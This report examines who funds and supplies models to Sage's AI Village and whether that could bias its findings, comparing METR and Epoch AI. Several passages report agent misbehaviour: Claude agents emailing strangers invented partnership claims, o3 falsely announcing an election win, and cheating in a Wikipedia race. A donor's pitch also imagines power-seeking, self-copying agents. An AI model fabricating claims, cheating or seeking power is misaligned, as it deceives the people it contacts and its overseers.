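# Who pays for nonprofit AI agent experiments, who supplies the models, and whether it biases the results

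## The AI Village and the two kinds of support such projects need

Small charities run some of the best-known public experiments on AI agents. They depend on donors to pay their staff and on AI companies to supply the models they study, which raises the question of whether they can report impartially on AI agents. The AI Village is a good case for examining this question because Sage, the US charity that has run it since April 2025, puts models from competing companies side by side in public and describes how they behave.

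An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a computer, over many steps toward a goal. The programmer Simon Willison, in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, defines it more briefly as a language model calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model only takes in text, and often images, and returns text. Its tools, memory and instructions come from the software around it, which researchers call the scaffold. A charity can write its own scaffold but can rarely train its own model.

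An AI agent project needs a developer, meaning a company that trains and supplies models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Developers usually keep their best models on their own machines and sell the use of them through an API, a paid interface to which outside software sends requests. They bill by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word or part of one. A developer can also give a project credits for free or discounted use, which are a gift in kind. Only the developer can grant early access, the use of a model before its public release. Projects that use open-weight models depend much less on the developer, since anyone with enough computing power can download the parameters and run the models without its consent. But the AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agents, found that most rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, which come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

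### How the AI Village works

Each agent in the Village has its own Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a place in a group chat. Sage's Adam Binksmith explains how the agents run in *How the AI Village works*. A server sends the model a prompt with three parts: basic information written by Sage about the agent's situation and tools, the agent's memory, and the latest events, including chat messages and the agent's recent actions and thoughts. The model replies by choosing a tool, for example to click at certain coordinates, type text or post to the chat. The server carries out the instruction, takes a screenshot and includes it in the next prompt.

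A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and hours of clicking would exceed that limit. After every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to write down what to keep. The note goes at the end of the agent's memory, and the agent starts a fresh session. When the memory grows too long, the agent must shorten it. Memories carry over from one goal to the next for months.

This makes it harder to draw conclusions about a particular company's model. The Village normally runs one copy of each model, and that copy's memory of earlier work can affect its behavior. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Sage's Shoshannah Tekofsky describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, logged repeated interface errors in its memory during a contest to sell merchandise and then began treating its later misclicks as bugs too. A fresh copy might never have developed this habit,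 so a single run can't show whether it came from the model or from its notes.

The loop also makes the supply of models important, because every turn requires another request to a model, with the prompt sent again. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, a profile of one Anthropic agent on the project's website, counts 61,342 computer actions in 790 active hours. Soon after the agent joined in June 2026, it went inactive for weeks because of export controls. An agent that runs on a closed model stops when it loses access to the model, even if its memory is intact and the charity has plenty of money.

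Sage's staff set the goals by posting a message in the chat, usually on a Monday, and keep a reminder of the goal in the prompt. Some goals are cooperative, such as organizing an event, and others are contests, such as a chess tournament. In some weeks the agents choose their own. The goals followed the weekly schedule less closely in the second half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 spent four months, from July to November, trying to make a profit from a merchandise store. On November 11 the agents began a shared task, a census of the world's AI agents. AI Digest's *GLM-5.2*, a profile of an agent from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes the census in some detail.

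Humans seldom step in once a goal is running. As of June 2026, Binksmith estimated that they sent one to four steering messages per 20-hour week, mostly to fix technical faults, clear up reasonable confusion about the setup, or bring back agents that had wandered far from the goal. For the first few months, however, any viewer could write in the chat, and people helped the agents, sent them on errands and occasionally trolled them. Sage closed the chat to viewers in the summer of 2025.

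Sage also requires agents to get approval from its staff before they contact a stranger or post on a website meant for people, and staff approve only messages that should be of real value to the recipient. Some check was clearly needed by the end of 2025. Tekofsky reports that Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails, of which only dozens reached anyone. Most of the 300 contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or about the popularity of a game.

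The agents act on their own, but a few people choose their goal and tools, decide when to correct them, and limit their contact with outsiders. Every experiment involves such choices, but they make the results depend on Sage's judgment at more points than the phrase "autonomous agents" suggests.

Tekofsky calls the AI Village's episodes existence proofs, meaning they show that an agent can do something but not how often it would. Christine Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, likewise treats the Village as a field site, not a controlled experiment, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). Other groups have tried designs that allow more comparison. Shaastra's *How AI agents societies evolve* describes a simulation by the New York company Emergence AI that placed ten agents in five parallel worlds so that an observer could compare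 the worlds. The Village has a single continuous history on the real internet, so there is no second run to compare it with.

### From four agents to 27

The project began with four agents that ran for two hours each weekday. Multiplying the number of agents by the hours they run gives a rough idea of how much its model use has grown since.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per day | Source |
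|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 | Tekofsky |
| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 | Tekofsky |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 40–50 | Tekofsky |
| June 2026 | over 15 | 4 | over 60 | Binksmith |
| Later in 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 | Kozobarich |

On these figures, the agents' combined daily running time rose 27-fold in well under two years. The token bill may not have risen in proportion, because models differ in price and speed. Still, a project that doubles its hours and keeps adding agents needs more money, more free model use, or cheaper models.

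The lineup has kept changing. By early December 2026, AI Digest's profile page *Claude Opus 4.6* listed 64 agents, including those that had left. Most came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the list also included some from Meta, xAI and several Chinese developers.

### Sage, METR and Epoch AI

Sage is a tax-exempt US charity whose stated mission is to build tools to make sense of the future. According to its donation page, *Sage Future*, it makes Fatebook, for recording predictions, and Quantified Intuitions, for practice in judging probabilities. The Village is part of a third project, AI Digest, which publishes interactive explainers and demonstrations of what AI models can do for policymakers and the public. AI Digest promises them "the ground truth of model capabilities". That is a strong promise for a project that produces existence proofs, which is why the charity's donors and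 suppliers are worth examining closely.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to learn whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Much of its work measures what agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to AI research without human help. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. METR is a good comparison because it publicly treats the two kinds of support differently. It takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses significant amounts of free tokens from developers. It also publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. Sage could face the same choice about which support to accept.

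Epoch AI began in 2021 as a volunteer group collecting data on machine learning models. It is now a research nonprofit that tracks the computing power, money and data centers behind AI, evaluates new models, and writes tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI* commits the organization to studying facts "without an agenda". The same page offers commissioned research and model evaluations to clients, including companies, and Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* presents FrontierMath as a collaboration with OpenAI, whose models are tested on it. METR accepts tokens from developers but not money, while Epoch AI does business with developers directly. Epoch AI is a useful example because it discloses much of this. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its larger donations by donor, date and in some cases purpose, including one for computing costs.

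### Four places where support could matter

Money and model access could affect at least four things: which projects exist, which models they test, how well each model can perform, and how researchers describe the results. Evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others.

A donor's most basic power is over whether an experiment happens and on what scale. Tekofsky attributes the Village's move to four hours a day to increased funding. A donor can have this kind of influence without reading drafts or asking for anything. If donors who worry about AI risk pay for most of the long public experiments, the public will see more experiments on the questions that worry those donors, though each experiment may still be honest. Sage's staff could not correct for this by being careful, because the selection happens before they start work.

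Developers have more influence over which models appear. Sage's rule is to add new frontier models from leading companies as they come out, but it needs the developer to offer access, and some agents have left because the developer shut their model down. Free credits or early access could tilt the lineup further toward companies that give them. An uneven lineup is only weak evidence of this, though, because gaps often have other causes. For example, xAI's Grok 4 left in October 2025 because, according to Tekofsky, it could not use the scaffold's tools.

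Elicitation, the effort made to get a model to perform as well as it can in a test, can also differ between models in the Village. Gemini agents get a couple of extra reminders about clicking, to prevent mistakes they kept making. DeepSeek-V3.2, which cannot process images, works only through typed commands. Sage tested whether its general scaffold holds agents back by running a second copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. Over four months, Sage's staff noticed no major difference between the two, Binksmith reports. This suggests that the general scaffold does not hold Opus 4.5 back much, but the comparison rested on the staff's impression of one copy in each setup, and it doesn't show whether the scaffold holds back models from OpenAI or Google more.

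This matters because Tekofsky also reports that Claude agents led on nearly every goal in 2025. At that time the agents worked mostly by clicking on screens, and Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale because it kept misclicking. Tekofsky expects that agents with this weakness would do better on text-only tasks. The Village has since moved in that direction. AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the agent of that name analyzed 17 months of logs and found a shift from graphical screens to the command line. A ranking of developers can therefore change with the scaffold, even if no one intends it. Support from a developer could add to the effect, for example if one company's credits paid for more testing of its own models than of its rivals'. This possibility is worth checking, but the unequal terms just described do not establish it.

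Wording is the hardest of the four to assess. The agents produce far more material than Sage can read or publish, so someone has to choose which episodes to report and how to describe them. Tekofsky writes that Gemini 2.5 Pro "tends to catastrophize"; another writer with the same logs might have said that it clicked badly and drew the wrong conclusion. A benchmark score limits how far a description can stray from the result, but most Village episodes have no score. The two groups of supporters might also prefer different accounts. A donor who fears AI could welcome an alarming story about any agent, while a developer would presumably like its own agents to seem able and well behaved.

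The agent profiles on the Village's website now include summaries written by Claude Sonnet 5.5, with a notice that they might contain inaccuracies. An Anthropic model therefore describes the conduct of Z.ai's agent as well as Anthropic's own. Sage has released more than a year of transcripts to researchers, who could test whether the summaries favor some companies' agents over others.

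## What the AI Village costs and who has paid for it

Sage offers its full budget to potential donors on request. The public version is AI Digest's fundraising appeal, *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, which Sage posted on the donation platform Manifund and last updated on June 5, 2025. It covers AI Digest's projects, including the Village, for twelve months from May 2025, but not Sage's forecasting tools. It describes three levels of funding.

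| Scenario | Total | Full-time posts | Marketing | Model use | Model use as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | $0.8M | 2.75 | $10,000 | $50,000 | 6% |
| Growth | $1.5M | 4.75 | $50,000 | $70,000 | 5% |
| Ambitious growth | $2.3M | 6.75 | $100,000 | $90,000 | 4% |

Marketing and model use together made up about 8% of each budget, and the rest was for staff, contractors and outside help with operations. A bigger grant would mostly have paid for more staff, and so more publications. AI Digest would have released a new explainer or demo every six to eight weeks under Continuation, and one or two a month under Growth. The Village's model use was less than 6% of the budget, because the $50,000 for models also had to cover AI Digest's other demos.

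Sage estimated that running the Village around the clock would cost about $500,000 a year on top of any of the three scenarios, and invited developers to cover this with research credits. Sage did not mention in its appeal any developer that had agreed to do so. A developer that covered the whole sum would have given nearly as much as AI Digest's largest grant up to then, which was $550,000, and could have become one of Sage's biggest supporters without giving it any cash.

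### The cost of an agent-hour

In June 2026, Binksmith said the Village was spending "on the order of $10k per month" on AI compute and infrastructure, with over 15 agents running 20 hours a week. That is about $120,000 a year, more than Sage's 2025 budget set aside for model use in its most ambitious scenario, though that budget figure may not have included infrastructure.

Fifteen agents working 20 hours a week run for about 1,300 agent-hours in a month of about 4.33 weeks, so $10,000 a month comes to about $7.70 per agent-hour. The next table applies that rate to larger versions of the Village, including the 27 agents and eight-hour days that Kozobarich reports for later in 2026.

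| Scale | Agent-hours per month | Cost per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 agents, 20 hours a week | 1,300 | $10,000 | $120,000 |
| 27 agents, 40 hours a week | 4,680 | $36,000 | $432,000 |
| 15 agents, around the clock | 10,920 | $84,000 | $1.0M |
| 27 agents, around the clock | 19,656 | $151,000 | $1.8M |

Only the first row is based on a figure from Sage, and that figure is approximate. "On the order of" could cover a bill of $7,000 or $15,000, and a lineup of 18 agents instead of 15 would lower the hourly cost to about $6.40. The other rows also assume that every cost rises in proportion to running time, but some infrastructure costs probably don't. For example, Sage gives each agent a Google Workspace account, which costs the same however long the agent works. The estimates for longer hours are therefore probably somewhat too high. However, a lineup with more of the newest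 models could cost more per hour, since developers tend to charge most for their best models. The true cost of an agent-hour would also be higher than $7.70 if a developer has supplied free use and Binksmith's figure leaves out its value.

Sage's 2025 estimate provides a rough check. The Village had four agents until the end of June 2025 and seven from July. Running them continuously, instead of on the schedule of the time, would have added about 33,000 agent-hours a year with four agents, or about 56,000 with seven. The extra $500,000 that Sage estimated therefore comes to about $15 or $9 per agent-hour. Sage did not say how many agents it assumed, or whether the sum included staff time to monitor the longer runs. Still, the two estimates are close enough to suggest that the cost was around $10 per agent-hour and had probably not risen by 2026.

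The cost of staff is harder to estimate. Under Continuation, about $740,000 was left after marketing and model use to cover 2.75 full-time posts, contractors and operations, or roughly $270,000 per post. In mid-2025 Sage expected one of its three staff members, Zak Miller, to spend most of his time on the Village. If the Village needs the equivalent of one such post, staff cost more than twice as much as models did in June 2026. With 27 agents running eight hours a day, models cost more than staff, at about $430,000 against $270,000. That makes credits much more valuable to Sage than they were when the Village was small.

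The Village lacks repeat runs, and Joel Becker, one of its donors, complained in a comment on the appeal that "the effective sample size is tiny". At the hourly rate, a week of the Village at its June 2026 size takes 300 agent-hours and costs about $2,300. Ten repeats would cost around $23,000, less than Becker himself gave, so the price of model use can't be the main reason Sage has not run them. Becker named limited staff time as one obstacle, and repeat runs would need a lot of it because someone would have to copy the agents' memories, set up new accounts, and read ten sets of transcripts. A donor who wanted stronger evidence from the Village would do better to pay for another researcher than for more tokens.

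### Money received and money hoped for

Sage's income has come in bursts. The charity reported no contributions in its 2023 tax return, which is available on Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofits' filings. It spent $230,053 that year, drawing on its reserves, which fell from $493,694 to $267,616.

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, made two grants of $550,000 each in 2024. One paid for AI Digest's explainers and demos, and Open Philanthropy placed it under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *Sage software tools for forecasting* records that the other went to Fatebook and Quantified Intuitions, so it should not count as support for AI Digest. Good Ventures' *Sage — AI 2025 Forecasting Questions* describes a $7,275 contract that Open Philanthropy agreed with Sage in November 2024 for questions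 on which people could forecast AI progress in 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which recommends grants funded mostly by the investor Jaan Tallinn, gave Sage a $10,000 speculation grant in 2024. Speculation grants are small awards that SFF makes before its main round is complete. Sage got nothing from the main round that year. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $170,000 for Sage's general support. That total includes a $20,000 speculation grant, so the main round added $150,000.

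All $170,000 came from SFF's "Freedom Track", which had three evaluators. The Main Track, with six evaluators, recommended nothing for Sage. SFF designed its process to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about, so an award like this needs only one or two enthusiastic evaluators rather than general agreement. SFF warns that Tallinn may not finalize every recommendation.

Several individuals also gave, according to their comments on the Manifund appeal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, gave $100,000 directly to Sage. Becker, a regrantor, gave $71,700 in three installments from a budget Manifund had given him to award as he judged best. Erik Jenner gave $25,000 and Thomas Larsen $10,000. Austin Chen and Neel Nanda gave smaller sums but didn't state the amounts.

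The table sets these gifts beside the money that Sage was still hoping for in June 2025.

| Funder | Year | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, for AI Digest | 2024 | $550,000 | Received |
| Open Philanthropy, for forecasting tools | 2024 | $550,000 | Received |
| Open Philanthropy, forecasting questions | 2024 | $7,275 | Contract awarded |
| SFF, speculation grant | 2024 | $10,000 | Received |
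| SFF, including $20,000 speculation grant | 2025 | $170,000 | $20,000 received, $150,000 recommended |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2025 | $100,000 | Announced by donor |
| Joel Becker, as regrantor | 2025 | $71,700 | Announced by donor |
| Erik Jenner | 2025 | $25,000 | Announced by donor |
| Thomas Larsen | 2025 | $10,000 | Announced by donor |
| Foresight Institute, for the Village | 2025 | $100,000 | Expected |
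| Open Philanthropy, renewal | 2025 | $600,000–800,000 | Hoped for |

The last row needs some explanation. Sage wrote that its contact at Open Philanthropy was sympathetic to funding AI Digest either at the Continuation level of $800,000 or at $100,000 to $200,000 below it. Sage estimated that this would leave a gap of no more than $80,000. The figures add up if Open Philanthropy gave at least $600,000, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, gave its $100,000, and SFF's first $20,000 made up the rest. If so, Sage's plan for simply carrying on relied on Open Philanthropy for at least three quarters of the money.

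Sage has not updated the appeal since June 2025, so the appeal doesn't show whether either hoped-for grant arrived. There is indirect evidence that a good deal more money came in. At the end of May 2025, AI Digest had enough to last until about February 2026. The later $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and $206,700 from the four individuals come to about $357,000. At the Continuation rate of roughly $67,000 a month, that would have carried AI Digest to about July 2026, or to an earlier date if Sage had already counted some of the individual gifts. But the Village was still running in November, with more agents and longer hours, and Tekofsky had attributed an earlier extension of its hours to increased funding. Either Sage received further grants or gifts in kind, or it cut its spending elsewhere. An Open Philanthropy renewal would be the simplest explanation, but the running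 hours alone can't confirm it. Another possible source is SFF, which planned to announce the results of its 2026 main round that September.

Some of the donors have close ties to the people they fund. Kokotajlo advises Sage on the Village. He also co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, with Eli Lifland, who co-founded Sage and remains an adviser. Becker disclosed a personal friendship with Lifland and with Misha Yagudin, another of Sage's founders. Larsen declared no conflicts of interest. Such ties are common in a small field, and they can help a donor judge whether a team is competent. But gifts from people who already knew and liked the team are weaker evidence of the project's quality than the same sums from strangers would be.

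Becker was the only one of the four to request a particular use for his money. He asked Sage to reserve it for the Village, which he preferred to AI Digest's other work, but he did not make this a legal condition. Kokotajlo gave his $100,000 on the basis of a public pitch he had written for the Village. The smallest budget was $800,000 and the model bill was perhaps $120,000, so gifts of this size are enough to shift a charity's priorities toward one of its projects.

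### How much depends on one funder

Open Philanthropy gave $550,000 of the $560,000 (98%) in 2024 grants that Sage listed for AI Digest. Sage's tax return for that year shows that it also had donors it did not list, and these figures exclude their gifts.

In the copy of Sage's 2024 return that Siviq reproduces, the main form lists contributions of $1,496,441, but a separate schedule lists only $1,234,225 in total support. The main form also shows an opening balance of zero, though Sage had ended 2023 with $267,616 in the bank. Subtracting that balance from the contributions on the main form, then adding the $5,400 that Sage earned from services, gives exactly $1,234,225. So Sage or its accountant almost certainly counted the money left over from 2023 as a new contribution, and the charity raised about $1.23 million in 2024.

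Open Philanthropy's two grants make up about 90% of that amount, assuming that Sage received both in full during the year. After SFF's $10,000, about $119,000 remains from other sources. The public copy of the return withholds donors' names, as US law allows, so it doesn't show whether this came from one donor or many. Using the $1.5 million on the main form instead would put Open Philanthropy's share at 74% and understate Sage's dependence on it.

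The funding base looks broader in 2025, but how much broader depends on the renewal. If Sage received every grant in the table, Open Philanthropy would account for between 56% and 63% of that year's money. If it received neither hoped-for grant, SFF would be the largest funder with 45%, followed by Kokotajlo with 27%. The names on Sage's list are also not necessarily independent sources of money. Tallinn's 2025 round with SFF also recommended $175,000 for the Foresight Institute, so part of the money behind two separate entries could be Tallinn's, though Foresight has other donors and may have used their money for the Village. Becker's contribution came from whoever had funded his budget at Manifund.

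Epoch AI depends even more heavily on one funder, as its public list of donations shows. The donations with stated amounts total $50.06 million, of which $47.85 million (96%) came from Coefficient Giving. A single $22.7 million grant in October 2026 makes up almost half of the total, but without it Coefficient Giving's share would still be 92%. The next largest sources are SFF, which gave $646,000 in two grants, and Tallinn, who gave $600,000 directly. The list omits donations below $70,000 and income from clients, and it gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving's share of all income must therefore be lower than 96%, but outsiders can't tell by how much without knowing the client income.

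Epoch AI's list includes a $600,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in July 2026 specifically for a compute budget. That is five times what the Village was spending per year on compute and infrastructure at about the same time. At the hourly rate above, a grant of that size would have paid for the Village's 27 agents to work eight-hour days for more than a year. A charity with a grant like this can pay developers for its model use like any other customer, so it depends less on their generosity and more on the donor's.

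According to METR's *Updates*, the organization secured commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 14, 2026, for work that includes risk assessments and investigations of AI incidents. Less than a year earlier, METR had suggested in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026. The $71 million is nearly 90 times Sage's Continuation budget, although commitments may be paid out over several years, so they aren't directly comparable to an annual budget.

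METR seems to have the most varied donors of the three. It names 17 donors or groups of donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving is not named, though the list ends with "many others". METR's first very large gift, about $17 million in October 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a funding collective housed at TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* lists the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation among the collective's members. None of these three is known mainly for funding work on AI risk.

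METR's list has no amounts, however, and does not show who committed the $71 million, so one donor could have supplied most of it. A funder on the list may have given very little. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR, under 1% of $71 million, and $428,000 of the recommended sum was payable only if METR raised matching donations elsewhere. Epoch AI's dependence on its main funder is very high and easy to measure. METR's is probably lower, but METR has not published enough to calculate it.

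A charity's dependence on a funder is also affected by how long it could survive if that funder left, not only by the share of money the funder supplies. In May 2025, Sage had about nine months of money for AI Digest and wanted at least twelve, so that it could plan ahead and hire good people. With only nine months of money and most of the next budget depending on one decision, it would have found it hard to turn down Open Philanthropy's money even if it had disliked the terms. Nothing in the appeal suggests that it did.

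## How funders' views about AI risk could shape the experiments

Most of Sage's known money comes from people and organizations that think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They could influence the Village without asking for a particular result, for example by picking grantees who already agree with them, leaving Sage worried about renewal, suggesting what the agents should do next, or judging the project by how many powerful people it reaches. There is some evidence on each of these, and not all of it suggests bias.

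### What the funders believe

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it funded Sage, makes its AI grants through a dedicated fund. In *Navigating Transformative AI*, the fund's staff see a strong possibility that AI will soon outperform humans at nearly all cognitive work. They expect faster science and better health if society handles this well. They also see serious risks from misuse, accidents and loss of control, and cite many experts who think such risks could endanger civilization. The fund supports safety research, policy work and training for newcomers to the field, along with projects that would matter most if transformative AI arrives soon. George Rosenfeld, a deputy director at Coefficient Giving whose area includes the AI fund, told friends and family in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026) that the current trajectory worries him.

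The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses its funders' priorities to guide its evaluators, but the evaluators are free to support other work. Jaan Tallinn, who funded the 2025 round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. In the institute's interview *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century* (2021), he discussed AI and synthetic biology as existential risks, meaning risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

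The Foresight Institute also worries about catastrophe, but it is at least as concerned about who holds power. Its call for grant proposals, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* (2026), asks for ways to coordinate AI systems without handing all the power to a single model, lab or government. The institute also warns that people can lose the benefits of AI by insisting on human control where it adds nothing. The part of its program closest to the Village is about interactions between many agents, where it warns of deception and collusion but also hopes that cooperation will expand greatly.

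These funders would not all want the same experiments. Foresight would presumably be as interested in agents that negotiate fairly as in agents that conspire. Coefficient Giving is concerned about loss of control, so it has more reason to look for agents that disobey.

### Kokotajlo's case for the Village

Daniel Kokotajlo has more roles in the project than any other donor. He suggested the idea to Sage in August 2024, about eight months before the launch, and advises Sage on the Village. He also coauthored the forecast *AI 2027*. He gave Sage $100,000 in June 2025 and explained why in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025), where he admitted to some bias because the Village was in significant part his idea.

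Kokotajlo called the Village a qualitative benchmark for what agents can do and what they tend to do. He compared it to a row of pictures that successive versions of an image generator had made from the same prompt, which show progress better than a list of scores. He argued that in most benchmarks someone has already broken the problem into pieces, whereas agents in the Village have to work out what an open-ended goal requires and can recruit humans to help. He thought this might reveal abilities and weaknesses that no one had thought to test for.

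He gave examples of what Sage might discover. OpenAI's o-series models might be significantly more power-hungry and manipulative than Claude over long periods. Models might deliberately break the rules their developers had trained them to follow. Agents with different long-term goals might all start seeking something like power, status or money, or they might become more erratic the longer they ran. Agents in large teams might help one another recover from errors, and so keep working for longer than METR's tests suggest.

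Most of the findings Kokotajlo listed would be worrying, and in the only one that compared companies, the manipulative models came from his former employer, OpenAI. But he offered them as possibilities, and one also allowed for the opposite result. Sage's later findings did not closely match his list. Tekofsky's main complaint about OpenAI's agents in 2025 was that they ignored their goals and distracted the others, and the agents that emailed strangers about nonexistent partnerships were Claude agents.

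Kokotajlo also hoped that the Village would go viral. He imagined viewers realizing that agents can pursue goals for a long time, that they might replace workers as well as assist them, and that they sometimes break their developers' rules. In the discussion below the pitch, he explained that this mattered so much to him because his main remaining hope was that people outside the AI companies would notice the danger of losing control of AI and end the race to superintelligence. No other donor to Sage has stated so clearly what they would like the public to conclude.

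He was just as open about how the project could backfire. It might add to the hype that helps AI companies raise money, though he thought they had plenty already. It might show the companies' own researchers where their agents fail, which he considered the most likely way for it to do more harm than good. Viewers might find the agents so adorable that they became comfortable with putting AI in charge. Companies might train their models to spread propaganda through the Village. He decided the benefits were worth these risks, and called his support "a big bet on the Truth".

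Several readers thought Kokotajlo had made a bad bet. One argued that testing what AI can do is probably harmful by default, because companies can use any easily repeated test as a training target. Another, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, would rather have spent the money directly on advocacy for a pause in AI development. Kokotajlo asked this critic whether the same objection applied to METR, and said he expected to learn about as much from the Village over the next few years as from METR's work.

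His critics were worried about AI too, and some of them did not want the Village to exist. Concern about AI risk therefore doesn't predict whether someone will fund the project, let alone which results they will want from it. A worried funder also needs accurate evidence. If agents are weaker than the funder believes, it may be spending money on the wrong problems, or years too early, so such funders have good reason to want honest results for their own decisions. But a funder who is already convinced of the danger could prefer that the public hear a vivid story rather than a typical one.

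### Choosing people who already agree

Sage shares much of its funders' outlook. In its 2025 appeal, AI Digest said it wanted to become a trusted source during an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. It prioritizes the capabilities it expects to matter most, such as speeding up AI research, acting independently and deceiving people. A group that expected AI to progress slowly might run agents for just as long but study, say, how often they get an invoice right.

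Sage did not adopt this outlook to win the grants it has listed. It launched AI Digest in October 2023, before Open Philanthropy's 2024 grant, and its co-founder Eli Lifland later coauthored *AI 2027*. But Sage was funding itself from reserves in 2023, and its appeal doesn't name the donors who had supplied them. The order of events makes it more likely that funders chose Sage for its existing views than that they changed those views, though earlier donors could have influenced it.

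Foresight Institute's rules show how a funder can favor projects that match its views. Its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) set a far higher standard for general proposals than for those that fit its chosen areas. In its 2026 call for proposals, Foresight asks how far a project would reduce existential risk from AI, and whether it could make progress before artificial general intelligence, which Foresight thinks may arrive soon. An applicant who doubted that AI poses an existential risk would have trouble scoring well. Foresight issued this call after Sage expected to receive its grant, so it shows the funder's general approach rather than the terms Sage met.

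Agreeing with the funders did not guarantee a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Main Track recommended $1.53 million for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organization, and nothing for Sage. Its evaluators included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its grave warnings about superintelligence, and Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Binksmith about the project that year for *The AI Village*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Only the Freedom Track's evaluators backed Sage, and the fund calculated that an average of all its evaluators' judgments would also have given Sage nothing.

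Selection can also make outside approval look more independent than it is. Sage's appeal lists a public endorsement from Luke Muehlhauser, who is now a managing director of the AI fund at Coefficient Giving, Sage's largest funder. His opinion is informed, but a prospective donor shouldn't treat it as independent of the funder's.

The shared community has even affected what the agents could achieve. When they were looking for an event venue, they approached Lighthaven, a place in Berkeley that is popular with people who work on AI safety. One of the people who turned them down commented under Kokotajlo's pitch that holding the event there would have felt more fake than at a mainstream venue, and worried that sympathetic insiders were undermining the test by helping the agents. A member of Sage's staff mostly agreed, and said that Sage was experimenting with closing the chat to viewers. Such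 help, even if well meant, would have made the agents look more capable than they were.

### Waiting for renewal

When Kokotajlo published his pitch, Sage was still waiting for Open Philanthropy and SFF to decide on its funding for the next year. A charity in that position has a reason to show its funders what they expect to see.

In the comments below the pitch, someone named Simeon asked Sage to choose less cute goals and to highlight the agents' "darker tendencies", such as cheating. A Sage staff member replied that Sage had already reported cheating in a race through Wikipedia, as well as false claims by OpenAI's o3, which had announced, without checking the result, that it had won a leadership election. But the staff member said the agents had generally been cooperative, clumsy and apparently well-meaning, so Sage had reported that, and hoped that more varied goals would eventually show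 the full range of their behavior.

Sage asked Simeon to suggest goals and defended its description of the agents as mostly harmless. It didn't use the opportunity to promise more alarming stories, which might have pleased funders who fear AI. This is only weak evidence of independence, because Simeon is not among the donors Sage has listed, and readers can't tell from a public comment what Sage wrote in its grant applications.

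A charity can still worry about money after a funder approves its grant if later payments depend on its progress. Foresight's 2025 rules allowed it to pay for longer or more expensive projects in installments as grantees reached milestones. By 2026 it usually paid in one lump sum, but kept installments for larger, multi-year projects. A milestone that required Sage to demonstrate collusion would give it a reason to keep changing the setup until some appeared, while one that only required it to keep the agents running for six months would let it report whatever happened. Neither Sage nor Foresight has published the terms of the $100,000 grant that Sage was expecting.

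### Suggesting goals and features

Kokotajlo ended his pitch by asking for several teams whose goals would sometimes conflict, such as one raising money for animal welfare and another trying to make a giant pile of paperclips. He wanted agents to have accounts from which they could buy themselves more computing power, and to be able to rewrite their own scaffolds and copy themselves. He hoped that some open-weight models would eventually run on their own hardware.

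Such features would make it easier to see whether agents seek resources or resist limits. They would also make that behavior possible, since an agent can't buy computing power until someone gives it an account. A donor who pays for these features therefore affects what behavior Sage can observe, even if Sage reports everything accurately.

Sage's own ideas that June included agents with independent goals, a Village of 100 agents, and agents that could clone and merge themselves. These resemble Kokotajlo's requests, as one would expect from a charity and its adviser, and it is hard to tell who persuaded whom. The Village itself is better evidence of his influence. A year after his gift, Kokotajlo had apparently not got most of what he asked for. When Binksmith explained the Village in June 2026, the agents ran in almost identical scaffolds and usually received their goals from Sage's staff.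 Sage had split them between two chat rooms by ability, not into rival teams. Binksmith mentioned no accounts for buying computing power and no agents that rewrote their own scaffolds.

An outsider could easily mistake agreement for influence. Simeon suggested that the agents try to make as much money as possible, because ordinary human ambitions might bring out worse behavior than charity fundraising. A Sage staff member replied that making money had already been a leading candidate for the first goal, but Sage had chosen charity because the agents had no bank accounts. Soon afterward, Sage had the agents compete to sell merchandise. Sage also invites suggestions from anyone who follows the project, so a donor's idea may be one among many.

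### Counting influence as success

AI Digest tries to help governments and AI companies make better decisions, mainly by informing people who work on policy and educated members of the public who are interested in AI. It gives policymakers some extra weight but doesn't design most of its work for them, partly because advisers told Sage that a broad audience would give it more influence in the long run.

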